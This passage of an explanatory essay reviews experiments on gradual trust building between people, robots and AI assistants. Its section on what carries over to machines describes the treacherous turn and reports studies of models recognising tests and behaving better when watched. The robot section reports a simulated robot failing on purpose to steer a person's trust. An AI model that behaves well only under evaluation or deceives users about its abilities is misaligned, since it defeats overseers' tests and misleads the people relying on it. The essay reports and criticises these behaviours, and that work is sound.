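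The students behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Depending on the version of the game, 54 to 69 percent of senders began with low trust. In the first round of the baseline version, human receivers repaid low trust 59 percent of the time, medium trust 29 percent and high trust 24 percent. Some receivers who repaid low trust would apparently have defaulted at higher stakes, although these rates compare different matches, not the same receiver at each level.

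Kartal and her co-authors also asked whether the option to start small left people better off. They compared each game with an all-or-nothing version that allowed only no trust or high trust, and scored joint earnings on a scale where 0 means no trust and 1 means full cooperation. In the baseline, the gradual game scored 0.33 and the all-or-nothing game 0.46. Enough receivers were trustworthy for most senders to take the risk, so testing them mainly delayed the gains. Receivers also tended to be more trustworthy in the all-or-nothing games. The gradual game did better only when the gains from trust were small and three of the eight receivers were computers that always defaulted. It then scored 0.13, and the all-or-nothing game 0.01. In two intermediate versions, the difference was not significant. Starting small is therefore worthwhile when bad partners are common or the loss from a betrayal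 is large relative to the gains from trust, and can be wasteful otherwise.

*Building rational cooperation on their own*, by Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, examines how steeply the stakes should increase. Pairs of students at the University of Wisconsin played two rounds of a prisoners' dilemma with a fixed total at stake across both rounds. In each round, a player could keep some tokens or give the partner three times as many. With four of the ten tokens in the first round, for example, a player chose between keeping 4 and giving 12, then between keeping 6 and giving 18 in the second. In five earlier sessions, a computer divided the stakes between the rounds at random, while in three new sessions the players proposed the division.

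Joint earnings peaked when players kept about 65 percent of the stakes for the second round, a little under twice the first-round stake, regardless of who chose the division. Moving more money to the second round encourages cooperation in the first, but it also makes that cooperation a worse predictor of second-round behavior, because more people cooperate only to set up the second round. Past a certain point, the temptation to defect outweighs the benefit. The two-deal problem involves the same tradeoff, but with a tenfold increase in stakes.

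Players had to learn to start small. In the first six rounds of the two 20-round sessions, 36 percent started small, putting more of the stakes second, while 61 percent put more of them first. By the last six rounds, 54 percent were starting small. In a 40-round session, the share rose from 45 to 64 percent. The groups were small (44 and 22 players) and some of the comparisons are not statistically significant, but the trend in the average choice is statistically reliable.

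Earnings in the later rounds were also about 10 percent higher when players chose the stakes than when the computer did, partly because players avoided bad divisions. Another reason seems to be that a partner's proposal served as a signal. In the later rounds, players were more likely to cooperate if they had made a balanced proposal and their partner's equally balanced one was used instead, presumably because they could see that the partner had similar intentions.

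In *One Step at a Time*, Ye and colleagues (2020) studied groups instead of pairs. Each member could contribute a set amount or nothing, and contributions paid off only if everyone contributed. The stakes were high throughout for some groups, started low and then jumped for others, and rose in steps for the rest. The groups whose stakes rose in steps coordinated best once the stakes were high. Nobody in this game gains by withholding a contribution when everyone else contributes. The experiment therefore supports using small steps to build confidence among people who want the same thing, but it doesn't test whether small steps expose people who want something else.

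Larger stakes do not always make people warier, either. In *Trust among Strangers*, Ho and Weigelt (2004) were surprised to find that players of a multi-stage trust game were both more trusting and more trustworthy when more money was at stake, although they became more reluctant to trust in the later stages. If an experiment raises the stakes as the relationship nears its end, researchers can't tell which change people are reacting to.

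### What carries over to machines

Ten good recommendations in a row are evidence that the adviser is competent, even if he is hostile. They may not show whether he will use that competence for the manager when more money is involved. This uncertainty about motive hardly matters for ordinary software. A program that reads invoices does not read small ones correctly in order to be given large ones, so its successes and failures are the kind of statistical evidence assumed in the previous section's calculations. The reason to doubt that its record will carry over is that the tasks may differ, and raising the stakes more slowly does not remove those differences.

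The motives of the people around the machine can still matter. A software company may have good reason to treat customers well during a trial period and less reason once they depend on the product. The threat of losing business gives the company, like Sobel's adviser, a reason to behave well, but that reason weakens near the end of the relationship. The program has no stake in the future, so the threat of switching it off cannot make it more careful. It also doesn't usually propose the terms of its own trial, so users lack the signal that Andreoni and colleagues found in their players' choices. However, its makers can run mass trials like the one with the forged letters, which are informative as long as the machine behaves the same way in a trial as in real use.

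The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes what he called the *treacherous turn*. An AI system whose aims conflict with those of its makers cooperates while it is weak, because they would otherwise correct it or shut it down, and acts on its own aims once they can no longer stop it. The hostile adviser reasons the same way with stakes of 1 and then 10. Bostrom's version is the hardest for a gradual schedule to deal with, because such a system might be very patient and might lose almost nothing by behaving well. His argument concerns what a capable system with long-range aims would have reason to do, and is not evidence that any existing system has such aims.

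Researchers have studied the narrower question of whether AI models recognise tests and behave differently in them. In September 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported on training designed to stop models from secretly breaking rules or withholding information. The training reduced the rate of these covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 percent to 0.4 percent across a range of tests. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and further experiments indicated that this awareness made covert actions less likely, so the researchers could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement. In the same month, Anthropic reported in its system card (safety report) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that suppressing the model's internal signals of test recognition led to more misbehaviour in some cases.

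A well-meaning model could recognise tests as easily as a hostile one, so recognising them does not imply a hostile motive. But the finding does weaken the inference makers would most like to draw about motive, from good conduct in a test to good conduct outside it. Giving a system small tasks first does not avoid this problem, because the system can easily tell a 40-euro invoice from a 60,000-euro transfer without working out whether anyone is testing it.

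## Experiments in which a machine begins with low-risk tasks

Because a robot arm that clears a table has no hidden motives, researchers can use one to study the simpler question of whether early success with safe objects makes people more willing to let the robot move a fragile one without stepping in. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) ran the most direct test in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*. They had seen inexperienced participants stop a robot from moving a wine glass it could handle, for fear that the glass would break.

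In the experiment, three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass stand on a table. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it carry on or intervenes and moves the object instead. The two of them share a score:

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person intervenes | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 0 | 0.67 |
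| Glass | 3 | −9 | 0 | 0.75 |

The last column applies the earlier break-even formula to the points. Someone who wants a high score should always let the robot take a bottle, because dropping it loses no points. She should let it take the glass only if she thinks it will succeed more than three times in four, the same threshold as for the office manager's Friday payment. The bottles may also look easier to grip than the wine glass, so the objects probably differ in perceived difficulty as well as stakes.

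### How the robot estimates trust and plans with it

The robot can't observe a person's trust, so Chen and colleagues first built a model of it from the answers of 222 online participants. Each participant watched videos of the robot reaching for objects, chose whether to intervene, saw the result, and answered Muir's questionnaire after every object. The robot always succeeded in one round of data collection and often failed in the other.

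The researchers estimated from these data that trust rose when the robot succeeded, fell when it failed, and stayed level or dipped slightly when the person intervened. To estimate how trust affects the decision to intervene, their model converts the person's trust in the robot into a belief that it will succeed with a particular object, then calculates the expected value of letting it try. An S-shaped curve turns this value into the probability that the person will let the robot carry on. For the glass, a belief of 0.75 gives an expected value of zero and a probability of 50 percent. A belief of 0.5 gives an expected loss of 3 points and a probability of 5 percent, while a belief of 0.9 gives a probability of 86 percent. For a bottle, the probability never falls below 50 percent, however low the belief. In this model, the stakes therefore affect whether people intervene but not how much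 they trust the robot.

The data gave only modest support for including trust in the model. A model in which people's beliefs about the robot never change predicted their choices almost as well with fewer parameters (its log-likelihood was −156.4, compared with −153.4 for the model with trust).

The robot plans its moves with a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, a standard method for choosing a series of actions when something that affects the results is hidden. Here the robot can see which objects are left but not how much the person trusts it. It gives a probability to each of seven levels of trust and repeats four steps until the table is clear:

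1. It chooses the object that should lead to the most points over the rest of the task, including the points that depend on how the choice changes trust.
2. It observes whether the person intervenes.
3. It raises the probability of the trust levels at which that response was likely.
4. It adjusts the probabilities again for the effect of the outcome on trust.

For example, suppose the robot's model starts with equal probabilities for low and high trust. Suppose also that a person with low trust would let the robot take the can 30 percent of the time, and a person with high trust 80 percent. If the person lets it take the can, the probability of high trust rises from 0.5 to 0.8/(0.3 + 0.8), or about 0.73. Letting it take a bottle would be much weaker evidence, because people with low trust usually allow that too.

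If the robot never fails, its best plan is to take the bottles first and the glass last. This order follows from the model rather than from a programmed rule to start with low-risk objects. In the model, people usually let the robot take bottles anyway, and each success makes them less likely to stop it from taking the glass.

### Fewer interventions, but no clear difference in trust

Chen and colleagues compared this robot with one that ignored trust and took the most valuable objects first, starting with the glass. Both robots always succeeded. The online experiment had 201 participants, and another 20 worked with a real robot in the laboratory. Each person saw only one of the two strategies.

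Teams scored significantly more points in both experiments when the robot started with the bottles. Online, people intervened 54 percent less often on the can and 31 percent less often on the glass than with the glass-first robot. In the laboratory, nobody stopped the bottles-first robot at the can, and people intervened 71 percent less often on the glass. With ten people in each group, that must mean two people intervened instead of seven. A difference that large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time, so the online figure of 31 percent is safer to rely on.

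The higher scores are not evidence independent of the interventions, because the robot never failed. A team that never intervened earned the full eight points, and each intervention lowered the score by the object's value. The experiment shows that the order of tasks changed how much people relied on the robot, but it can't show whether they became better at judging when to rely on it, because relying on it was always right.

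People's trust rose as the robot succeeded, but average trust did not differ significantly between the two strategies, even though trust was supposed to explain the difference in interventions. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to a *primacy effect*, in which people give more credit for early successes than for later ones. More people stopped the glass-first robot at the start, which did not raise their trust. Those who let it continue saw an impressive success straight away, and their trust rose more than if the same success had come later. These two effects could cancel out in the average. In the laboratory, trust did rise more when the robot moved the can or the glass earlier.

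This explanation is plausible, but the researchers offered it after seeing the results. The missing difference also may not matter much, because the strategy only needs trust to be high when the robot reaches for the glass. By then, people with the bottles-first robot could have seen it clear four objects, while people with the other robot had seen it clear none. Trust could differ at that moment even if its average over the whole task was the same. A better test would compare the ratings people gave just before the robot reached for the glass.

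Even that comparison would not show that low stakes made people intervene less. The two strategies differed in the whole order of objects, so the glass came last for one group and first for the other. People might have intervened less after any four successes, or lost interest in intervening. Another group could watch the robot clear four objects with high penalties before the glass. If that group intervened just as rarely, the effect would come from the number of successes rather than the low stakes. Low stakes probably help people see the robot succeed, because they have little reason to stop it from moving a bottle, but a demonstration could do the same.

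The stakes in the experiment were also lower than in a serious decision. Participants received a flat payment of one dollar online or ten dollars in the laboratory, so a broken glass lost them only points. In every task, the robot picked up an object and put it away, so the results provide little evidence about whether trust carries over between different kinds of task, such as filing invoices and judging letters.

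### A robot that fails on purpose

Chen and colleagues then used their model to simulate a robot that drops the glass nine times in ten. Letting this robot take the glass loses 7.8 points on average, so the person should intervene. The same planning method had this robot start with the glass, because people are most likely to intervene before they have seen the robot succeed. Starting with the bottles is therefore a good strategy only for a robot that can also handle the glass.

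Next, the researchers allowed the robot to fail deliberately and cut the reward for a bottle from 1 point to 0.3. The best plan was to begin with the can to test how much the person trusted the robot. If the person intervened, trust was already low, and the robot could reach for the glass because the person would probably intervene again. If the person let it take the can, trust was probably too high, so the robot deliberately failed with all three bottles before reaching for the glass. By then, the person was likely to stop it.

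The sacrifice is worthwhile because it loses few points. Failing with three bottles loses at most 0.9 points, so it is worth doing if it makes the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to intervene at the glass. If each bottle were worth a full point, failing would lose up to 3 points, and the person would have to become at least 38 percentage points more likely to intervene.

The researchers compared this plan with one that aimed only to make trust as high as possible. The trust-maximising robot started with the glass because an intervention would prevent the person from seeing it fail, and because a failure would lose less trust early on, when trust was lower. Over 10,000 simulated runs of each plan, the trust-maximising robot scored an average of −1.65, and the robot that aimed for points scored −1.36.

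The gap is small, and its statistical significance means little, because enough simulated runs will make almost any difference significant. The result also depends on the model predicting people's behaviour accurately. The researchers did not test whether real participants would step in when the robot reached for the glass after watching it fumble three bottles. But the simulation illustrates why trust is a poor goal for a designer. People do better when they know about a machine's serious weaknesses, and a machine built to maximise trust will tend to hide them.

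The obvious objection to deliberate failure is that it manipulates the person, who makes the right decision about the glass because she has a false belief about the bottles. Chen and colleagues describe the strategy as calibrating trust. That makes sense if trust is a single number, because a lower number is more accurate for the glass. Judged task by task, however, her trust becomes more accurate for the glass and less accurate for the bottles. The researchers acknowledge that a measure with several dimensions might describe trust better. They also assume that people do not expect the robot to deceive them. If people found out that it sometimes dropped things on purpose, they could no longer judge its ability from its failures.

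The strategy can be defended on the grounds that the person shares the robot's score, so the deception serves her interests, and that the arm in the study could not speak. But a designer could usually give such an arm a warning light. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, found that feedback about a robot's confidence changed how people divided control with it, independently of trust. *The role of successful human-robot interaction on trust* (2021) describes other research in which a robot's warnings before possible drops in performance kept people's trust ratings from falling. An honest warning might therefore persuade someone to take the glass without making her doubt the robot's skill with bottles.

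Taking the bottles first is less objectionable because the robot really does succeed with them, but it still chooses them partly to influence the person. A company that cared more about reducing interventions than breakages could use the same order for a robot that drops most glasses.

### How much first experiences matter

If the primacy effect is real, a machine's first few results could determine how people treat it later. The evidence is strongest for early failures, and much of it comes from experiments in which participants drove a real robot through a slalom course. They had a second task at the same time, so they needed to let the robot steer itself for much of the run, but they could switch to shared control. The experimenters made the robot less reliable early, in the middle or late in the run.

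*Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012) reports that drops in a robot's reliability affected both people's trust and how often and when they switched modes. It also reports that people's trust had more to do with their own actions than with the robot's performance. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of the work by Desai's group, early failures led to dramatically lower trust than late ones. In the 2013 experiment, questionnaires given after a run masked the loss of trust from early failures, so studies that ask about trust only at the end may underestimate the effect.

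Lower trust did not necessarily make people quicker to take control. Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues reanalysed the 2012 data in *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes* and found that people took longer to react to the robot's errors when it became unreliable near the start. That finding is based on fewer than 40 occasions when someone switched modes after a warning. Among these people, those who had received more warnings reported lower trust but left the robot in charge for more of the time. Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that these people couldn't tell the robot's errors from their own and settled for the easier option. It's also possible that people heard more warnings because they left the robot in charge for longer.

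Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, studied first impressions over several days. In three sessions held two days apart, 201 people searched for the one house out of 12 that met a list of requirements. They could ask a recommendation system for help and earned a 25 pence bonus for each correct answer. Within each session, the system's advice was either always right or always wrong, and the eight groups covered every possible order of these sessions.

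When only one of the three sessions was good, average trust was significantly higher if that session came first than if it came last. When two were good, the order made no significant difference. Among people who had a bad session followed by two good ones, trust in the system rose during both good sessions. A bad start therefore matters less if enough good results follow.

A good start could also make people less careful. In groups that received good advice in the first session and bad advice in the second, 30 to 44 percent of the people who looked at the suggested house submitted it, although it was wrong. In groups that received bad advice in both sessions, 0 to 20 percent did. These groups were small, and the effect did not grow with a longer record. After two good sessions, only 11 percent submitted the wrong house in the third, perhaps because they had become better at the task. Participants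 could also check the house's details before submitting it, which the manager cannot do with her letter.

More recent experiments help to show how long an early failure affects trust, though they do not repeat the table-clearing study. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, asked 326 people to bet two dollars either on a robot putting a bottle in the bin or on a coin toss. These bets measure trust well because the stakes never change and betting on the robot makes sense whenever its chance of success is above 50 percent. The researchers combined each bet with the person's confidence in it to give a score from −5 to 5.

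People watched one of 11 videos, which included five kinds of failure, and then two videos in which the robot succeeded. The robot's score fell by an average of 3.4 points if it failed to grip the bottle in the first video, and by 2.5 points if it froze. The score fell much less if the robot put the wrong object in the bin, and 42 percent of those who saw it throw away a reusable flask thought it had succeeded. (The differences between kinds of failure fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests.) After two successes, scores were above their starting level in every group, but people whose first video showed only a failure still averaged 3.9, compared with 4.6 for the others.

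So a couple of successes on the same task repaired most of the damage, although the small remaining gap is consistent with a primacy effect. But a person may not see those successes before the next important decision. *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette and Wagner, 2015) found a significant loss of trust after a single failure in a navigation experiment with only two rounds.

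Early success does little to protect trust when a machine later fails. In a construction task in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics and Trust Repair* (2025), average trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a robot delivered materials successfully and displayed a happy face. It then fell to 57.0 after a failure, below where it had started, and recovered to 65.6 when the robot apologised. The robot had succeeded only once before it failed, which is a very short record.

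### Machines that become more or less reliable

A machine may also change after people have learned about it in a trial period. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, asked people to judge whether a pattern of squares was mostly blue or mostly orange. People gave an answer, saw an automated aid's recommendation, and could then change their answer. Over 300 trials, the aid's accuracy rose from 50 to 100 percent for one group and fell from 100 to 50 percent for the other.

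The final analysis, which covered 80 people, found no significant change in trust in either group, and people trusted an aid that had become perfect no more than one that had become useless. But their behavior followed the aid's accuracy to some extent, as the rate at which they switched to its answer trended upwards when it improved and downwards when it got worse. Holland and colleagues were building on an earlier study by Rittenberg and colleagues, in which trust fell in both groups even though people's performance also followed the aid's accuracy.

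Holland and colleagues suspect that people lacked the feedback they needed to judge how well they were doing. That would explain why their trust stayed flat, but not why their reliance changed. People may have switched to the aid's answer more often without trusting it more, because a perfect aid disagrees with them only when they are wrong, and they are probably less sure of their wrong answers. Either way, a long run of correct answers is unlikely to build trust if people can't tell that the answers are correct.

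People can also get used to a machine's mistakes. *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) reports an experiment with a robot that helps people bathe. Trust fell when the robot began to make errors but returned almost to its starting level while the errors continued. The cause is unclear, though one suggestion is that the errors did not seem very serious.

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, found more direct evidence that people partly forgive harmless errors. They gave 75 people a 40-question memory test and an automated aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time. After each question, participants learned whether their final answer was correct, then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. Correct advice raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, and wrong advice lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0, so it took about three successes to make up for one failure.

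The size of each change in trust also depended on whether the aid's advice changed the person's answer. When people had the right answer and the aid recommended the wrong one, their trust fell by 5.0 points if they switched to the wrong answer and 3.7 if they kept their own. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when it led people to correct a wrong answer and 1.2 when they had already been right.

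Both findings complicate the advice to start small. A machine will probably gain trust slowly on jobs that its user finds easy, because it rarely prevents a mistake she would have made. Its errors on minor jobs will often do no harm, so she may forgive too many of them and finish the trial trusting the machine more than its error rate justifies. The office manager could guard against this by tallying the assistant's errors, including the misfiled invoices that she finds before anyone needs them.

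## Experiments on whether trust moves from one task to another

The table-clearing robot did only one kind of work, but the office manager's decision depends on whether trust carries over from one kind of work to another. Researchers have measured this directly in two experiments, one with a household robot and a simulated car, the other with an AI assistant that does three unrelated jobs. Neither experiment varied the stakes. In related studies, researchers have tested whether one machine's failure lowers people's trust in other machines.

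### A household robot and a simulated car

Soh and colleagues developed the Gaussian process model described earlier from an experiment with 32 people, most of them in their twenties. In the household setting, a robot performed live in a laboratory that resembled a studio flat, where its tasks were either to pick up and place objects or to find its way around the room. In the driving setting, participants wore a virtual-reality headset and sat in a self-driving car that either parked or handled lane merges, junctions and roundabouts.

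Each setting had 12 tasks, and the experiment went through the same four stages in both:

1. Participants sorted the tasks by category and difficulty, with three easy and three hard tasks in each category. They mostly agreed with one another. Fetching a bottle of soda counted as easy, for example, and fetching a lemon as hard.
2. They rated their trust in the machine on three of the tasks, from 1 to 7.
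3. They watched it attempt two other tasks, which shared a category and a level of difficulty. It either succeeded at both or failed at both.
4. They rated the same three tasks again.

The researchers chose the three rated tasks to separate the effects of category and difficulty. One matched the demonstrations in both, one was in the same category but easier or harder, and one was equally difficult but in the other category.

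After the household demonstrations, people's trust in a task of the same category differed by an average of only 0.28 points from their trust in the tasks they had just seen, compared with 1.78 points for the other category. (The 0.28 figure apparently covers only the task that also matched in difficulty.) The driving results had the same pattern. In both settings, the demonstrations also changed trust more for tasks in the same category than for tasks in the other. Participants often cited similarity in their written reasons. For example, one trusted the robot with a can of chips because it was shaped like the soda bottle.

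Soh and colleagues conclude that a little trust also moved between categories, because ratings for the other category changed by significantly more than zero. This test is weaker than it sounds because they measured the size of each change and ignored its direction. A rating that fell from 5 to 4 after a successful demonstration adds as much to the average as one that rose from 5 to 6. People rarely give exactly the same ratings twice, so the average would be above zero even if no trust had moved. The larger change within a category is safer evidence, because this inconsistency should affect both categories about equally.

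Participants also answered Muir's questionnaire, which measures general trust. Their scores correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with their trust in tasks that resembled the demonstrations, but only at 0.5 to 0.6 with their trust in tasks from the other category. Squaring these correlations shows that general trust shared about 87 percent of its variation with trust in the similar tasks, but only 25 to 36 percent with trust in the others. People asked to rate a machine in general therefore seem to rate mostly what they have just watched it do. If the office manager gave her assistant nine out of ten after a morning of invoices, that score would predict her trust in it with invoices much better than her trust in it with letters.

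### Easy tasks and hard ones

People who watched a machine succeed at a hard task trusted it almost as much with an easier one in the same category. After a success at an easy task, they were more doubtful about the harder one. The average gaps between trust in the task people saw and trust in the one they did not, in points on the seven-point scale, were:

| | Saw a hard task, rated an easier one | Saw an easy task, rated a harder one |
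|---|---|---|
| Household robot | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Simulated car | 1.25 | 2.43 |

The paper prints the two household averages the other way round, almost certainly by mistake, since that order contradicts both the sentence they appear in and the graph's caption, and doesn't fit the driving result. Each group in the comparison had only about eight people. Among people who saw failures, distrust seemed to carry over more readily to harder tasks than to easier ones, but this difference was not statistically significant.

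This asymmetry complicates plans to build trust with easy tasks first. A person who has seen a machine succeed only at easy tasks still doubts it can do the hard one, which is usually the one that matters. Seeing it succeed at the hard task would have reassured her about the easy ones too.

However, the gap may depend less on how much trust grew than on where it started. Suppose two people both start with a trust of 5 in an easy task and 3 in a hard one. The first sees the easy task succeed, and their trust rises to 7 and 5. The second sees the hard task succeed, and their trust rises to 7 for both. Each person's trust in the task they did not see has risen by two points, but the first has a gap of two and the second has none. Soh and colleagues analysed difficulty by comparing gaps rather than rises, so easy successes may still have raised trust in harder tasks considerably, even though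 two demonstrations did not remove the doubts.

This also explains why the result need not conflict with the table-clearing experiment, in which people were less likely to stop the robot at the wine glass when it started with the bottles. Easy successes can narrow a gap without closing it. The laboratory version of that experiment even agrees with the robot-and-car study, since trust rose more when the robot moved the can or the glass earlier.

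The two experiments also varied different things. The penalty in points was far larger for dropping the wine glass than for dropping a bottle, whereas Soh's participants had nothing to lose and sorted the tasks by difficulty alone. They generally put the plastic cup among the easy objects and the glass cup among the hard ones, although two cups of similar shape should be about equally easy to grip. They may still have been considering what would happen if the robot dropped the glass cup.

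If the asymmetry is really about difficulty, it counts against starting with easy tasks, but not against starting with harmless trials of the hard task, such as the test with forged letters suggested earlier.

The experiment is very different from the manager's Friday decision in other respects. Each participant saw only two demonstrations, reported trust on a scale and never had to rely on the machine. The researchers deliberately avoided catastrophic failures. The robot failed to grip an object or went to the wrong place, and the car stopped short of a parking space or left the road and halted. Soh and colleagues expect their results to hold when the machine's actions affect a person's own goals, but the participants had no goals of their own at risk in this experiment.

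### One assistant, three unrelated jobs

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave people a longer record to learn from. 240 American adults did three tasks with what appeared to be a single AI assistant: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning a day's travel, and answering questions about pictures. The researchers wrote the assistant's answers in advance so that it was right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on travel and 90 percent on pictures. Each person did ten rounds of each task, for a total of 7,200 rounds, with the tasks in random order.

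In every round, the participant either answered alone or let the assistant answer. The screen then showed the correct answer and the assistant's, and the participant estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the assistant was to get the next question right. This estimate is a good measure of trust for this purpose because it concerns one task at a time and can be compared with the assistant's true accuracy.

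Someone whose estimate was ten points higher at the end of one job began the next with an estimate three to four points higher. Some of that link must come from temperament, because an optimist will give high estimates at the end of one job and the start of the next even if nothing carries over between them. When Biswas and colleagues controlled for these lasting differences between people, the three to four points shrank to 0.4 and were no longer statistically significant.

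That test probably errs in the other direction. It uses only two changes of job per person, and a person's estimate at the end of the second job depends partly on the estimate at its start, which pulls the result down.

Because the jobs came in random order, temperament could not affect which job came before, which makes for a better comparison. For every ten percentage points of additional accuracy the assistant had shown on the previous job, people's starting estimate for the next was about 0.9 points higher. Someone who had just done the picture questions, where the assistant was right nine times in ten, would therefore start about five points higher than someone who had just done the grammar questions, where it was right three times in ten. Once the researchers allowed for what people believed at the end of the previous job, the assistant's accuracy on that job made no further difference,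 so the experience seems to have carried over through people's impressions of it.

Five points is not much for such a large difference in performance. In the same experiment, people who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general willingness to trust automation started each job with estimates about eight points higher. People's existing attitudes seem to have mattered at least as much as ten rounds of watching the assistant do very well or very badly.

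Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as a departure from rational belief because they consider the tasks unrelated. This seems too strict. The assistant was the same each time, so someone who has never seen it answer a picture question has some reason to consider its other work. In the Gaussian process model, a perfectly rational person would carry over a little trust between any two tasks she considered at all alike.

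### Estimates that did not move

The experiment also tested how quickly people learned within a job. Before each job, the researchers asked people how reliable they would think the assistant was if its next answer were right, and if it were wrong. The two replies show how firmly someone holds a belief. Suppose a woman expects the assistant to be right 60 percent of the time, and says that a right answer would raise this to 64 percent and a wrong one would lower it to 54 percent. She is reasoning as if she had already seen nine answers and 5.4 of them were right, since a tenth answer would make the total 6.4 out of 10 if right and 5.4 out of 10 if wrong. Bayes' rule then determines how much each later answer should change her estimate.

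On average, people moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the rule required. The woman's estimate would go up by about two points after the first success instead of the four she had predicted.

That average combines many rounds in which people left their estimate unchanged with a minority in which they made larger revisions. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), a later reanalysis of the same data, found that 67.3 percent of estimates did not change after feedback on a success or failure. Those that did change moved about 95 percent as far as Bayes' rule required. The second figure somewhat overstates how well people updated, because it leaves out every round in which they should have changed their estimate and didn't.

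Estimates were more likely to change when the result was further from what the person expected. A long run of expected successes therefore soon stops adding much trust, as in the models described earlier, and leaves little new trust to carry over to other tasks. Visible changes were somewhat more common in the first three rounds of a job than later.

An unchanged estimate doesn't prove that someone learned nothing. A participant might think slightly better of the assistant but not bother to move the slider from 70 to 71, or might be tired of answering the same question. Biswas and colleagues stress that their data cannot distinguish these cases. But the participants whose estimates never moved did not start out accurate. Their estimates were an average of 29.5 points from the assistant's true accuracy at both the start and the end of a job. Everyone else's estimates began an average of 30.5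 points away and ended 21.1 points away.

People were more willing to let the assistant answer when they thought it more accurate, and less willing when they felt confident in their own ability. In the original analysis, a ten-point higher estimate of the assistant's accuracy multiplied the odds of delegating by about 1.2, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 55 percent. Combined with the five points that carried over, this suggests that when the assistant did much better on one task, the chance of delegating on the next rose by only two or three percentage points. This calculation is rough because the link between estimates and choices is a correlation, but there are few other ways to estimate how much success on one task affects reliance on another.

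The researchers did not vary the stakes, which were low. Participants could earn a bonus of up to £3 over 30 rounds, or up to ten pence a round on average. They also learned the correct answer immediately, whereas the manager may not find out whether the letter was forged until the money has gone.

### How distrust spreads to other machines

Trust might also move between separate machines, or between the parts of one system. Mator and Piper's slides on drone research, *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, set out two theories. One is that operators judge each component by its own reliability. The other is that they form one level of trust for the whole system, so errors by one component lower their trust in the rest. This second theory applies the idea of general trust to a group of machines. Its best-known support is a 2009 study by Keller and Rice, in which errors by unreliable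 components led people to trust the reliable ones less. Researchers call this the *contagion effect* or the *pull-down effect*.

Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, Mator, and three colleagues then looked for the effect in experienced fighter pilots. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) reports the experiment. Thirteen pilots, some of them retired, sat in a realistic cockpit simulator and supervised four drones through six scenarios. In two scenarios, all the drones worked perfectly. In the other four, one drone made an error, which Mator and Piper describe as lagging behind the formation before correcting itself. If the pilot didn't report the error within 20 seconds, an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset. At the end of each scenario, the pilot chose one drone to strike a high-value ground target.

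The pilots did not trust the reliable drones significantly less when another drone had made an error. They seem to have judged each drone on its own performance, although watching an unreliable one took more mental effort. In some scenarios, the researchers labeled the drones as two types, SNAKE and LION, and suggested that the types had different capabilities. They expected this might help pilots judge the drones separately, but it made no clear difference.

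The experiment is valuable because earlier research on the effect took place in laboratories, and these participants knew the work. But it is weak evidence that distrust doesn't spread. With 13 pilots, a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed, and Lyons told Dolan that the result needs replication. The error was also mild, and the pilots always knew which drone had made it. Distrust may spread more easily when people can see that something went wrong but not which component was at fault.

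The choice of a drone for the strike could not have revealed a general loss of trust either, because a pilot who had come to doubt all four drones would still have had to pick one, and would presumably have picked one that had not lagged. Only the questionnaire could detect whether distrust had spread to the drones that had not lagged. A better behavioural test would let the pilot call off the strike or assign it to a crewed aircraft.

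Other studies suggest that distrust can spread between unrelated systems. *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024), a short conference paper, used a survey-based experiment to test whether one algorithm's poor performance puts people off unrelated ones. Biswas and colleagues report that it did, and that the effect was mediated by people's confidence in what humans and AI can achieve together.

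One explanation for such results is that people see AI systems as more alike than they see other people. An employer learns little about one clerk from another's mistake, but she may treat one algorithm's mistake as evidence about other algorithms. Marketing researchers call this *algorithmic transference*. It would help explain why the fighter pilots behaved differently, since they had four individual drones and a reason to keep track of each.

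Moral judgments can spread in the same way. In *The AI Double Standard* (2024), Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis told people about a chatbot or a human assistant that behaved immorally. In the first of two experiments, with 720 participants, this lowered people's moral opinion of the individual and of the whole group (all chatbots or all human assistants). From both experiments, the researchers conclude that people judge AI systems more harshly than humans when a member of the group does wrong.

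These judgments concern whether AI systems act well and deserve moral concern, so they are closer to trust in benevolence and integrity than to trust in ability. Distrust of a system's benevolence or integrity can reasonably spread further across tasks. The manager would mainly learn about her assistant's reading from a misread invoice, but a hidden courier commission would give her reason to doubt it on any job where its maker could profit, even if the job required very different skills.

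### Whether failure travels further than success

It is unclear whether bad experience spreads more readily than good, mainly because so few studies have compared the two. Research on contagion between machines has concentrated on failures and misconduct, not on whether one excellent system raises trust in the machines around it. The two experiments on transfer between tasks included good performance, but Soh and colleagues had too few participants to compare confidently how far the effects of successes and failures spread. In the experiment with three jobs, the five points that carried over could reflect good work raising people's expectations, poor work lowering them, or both.

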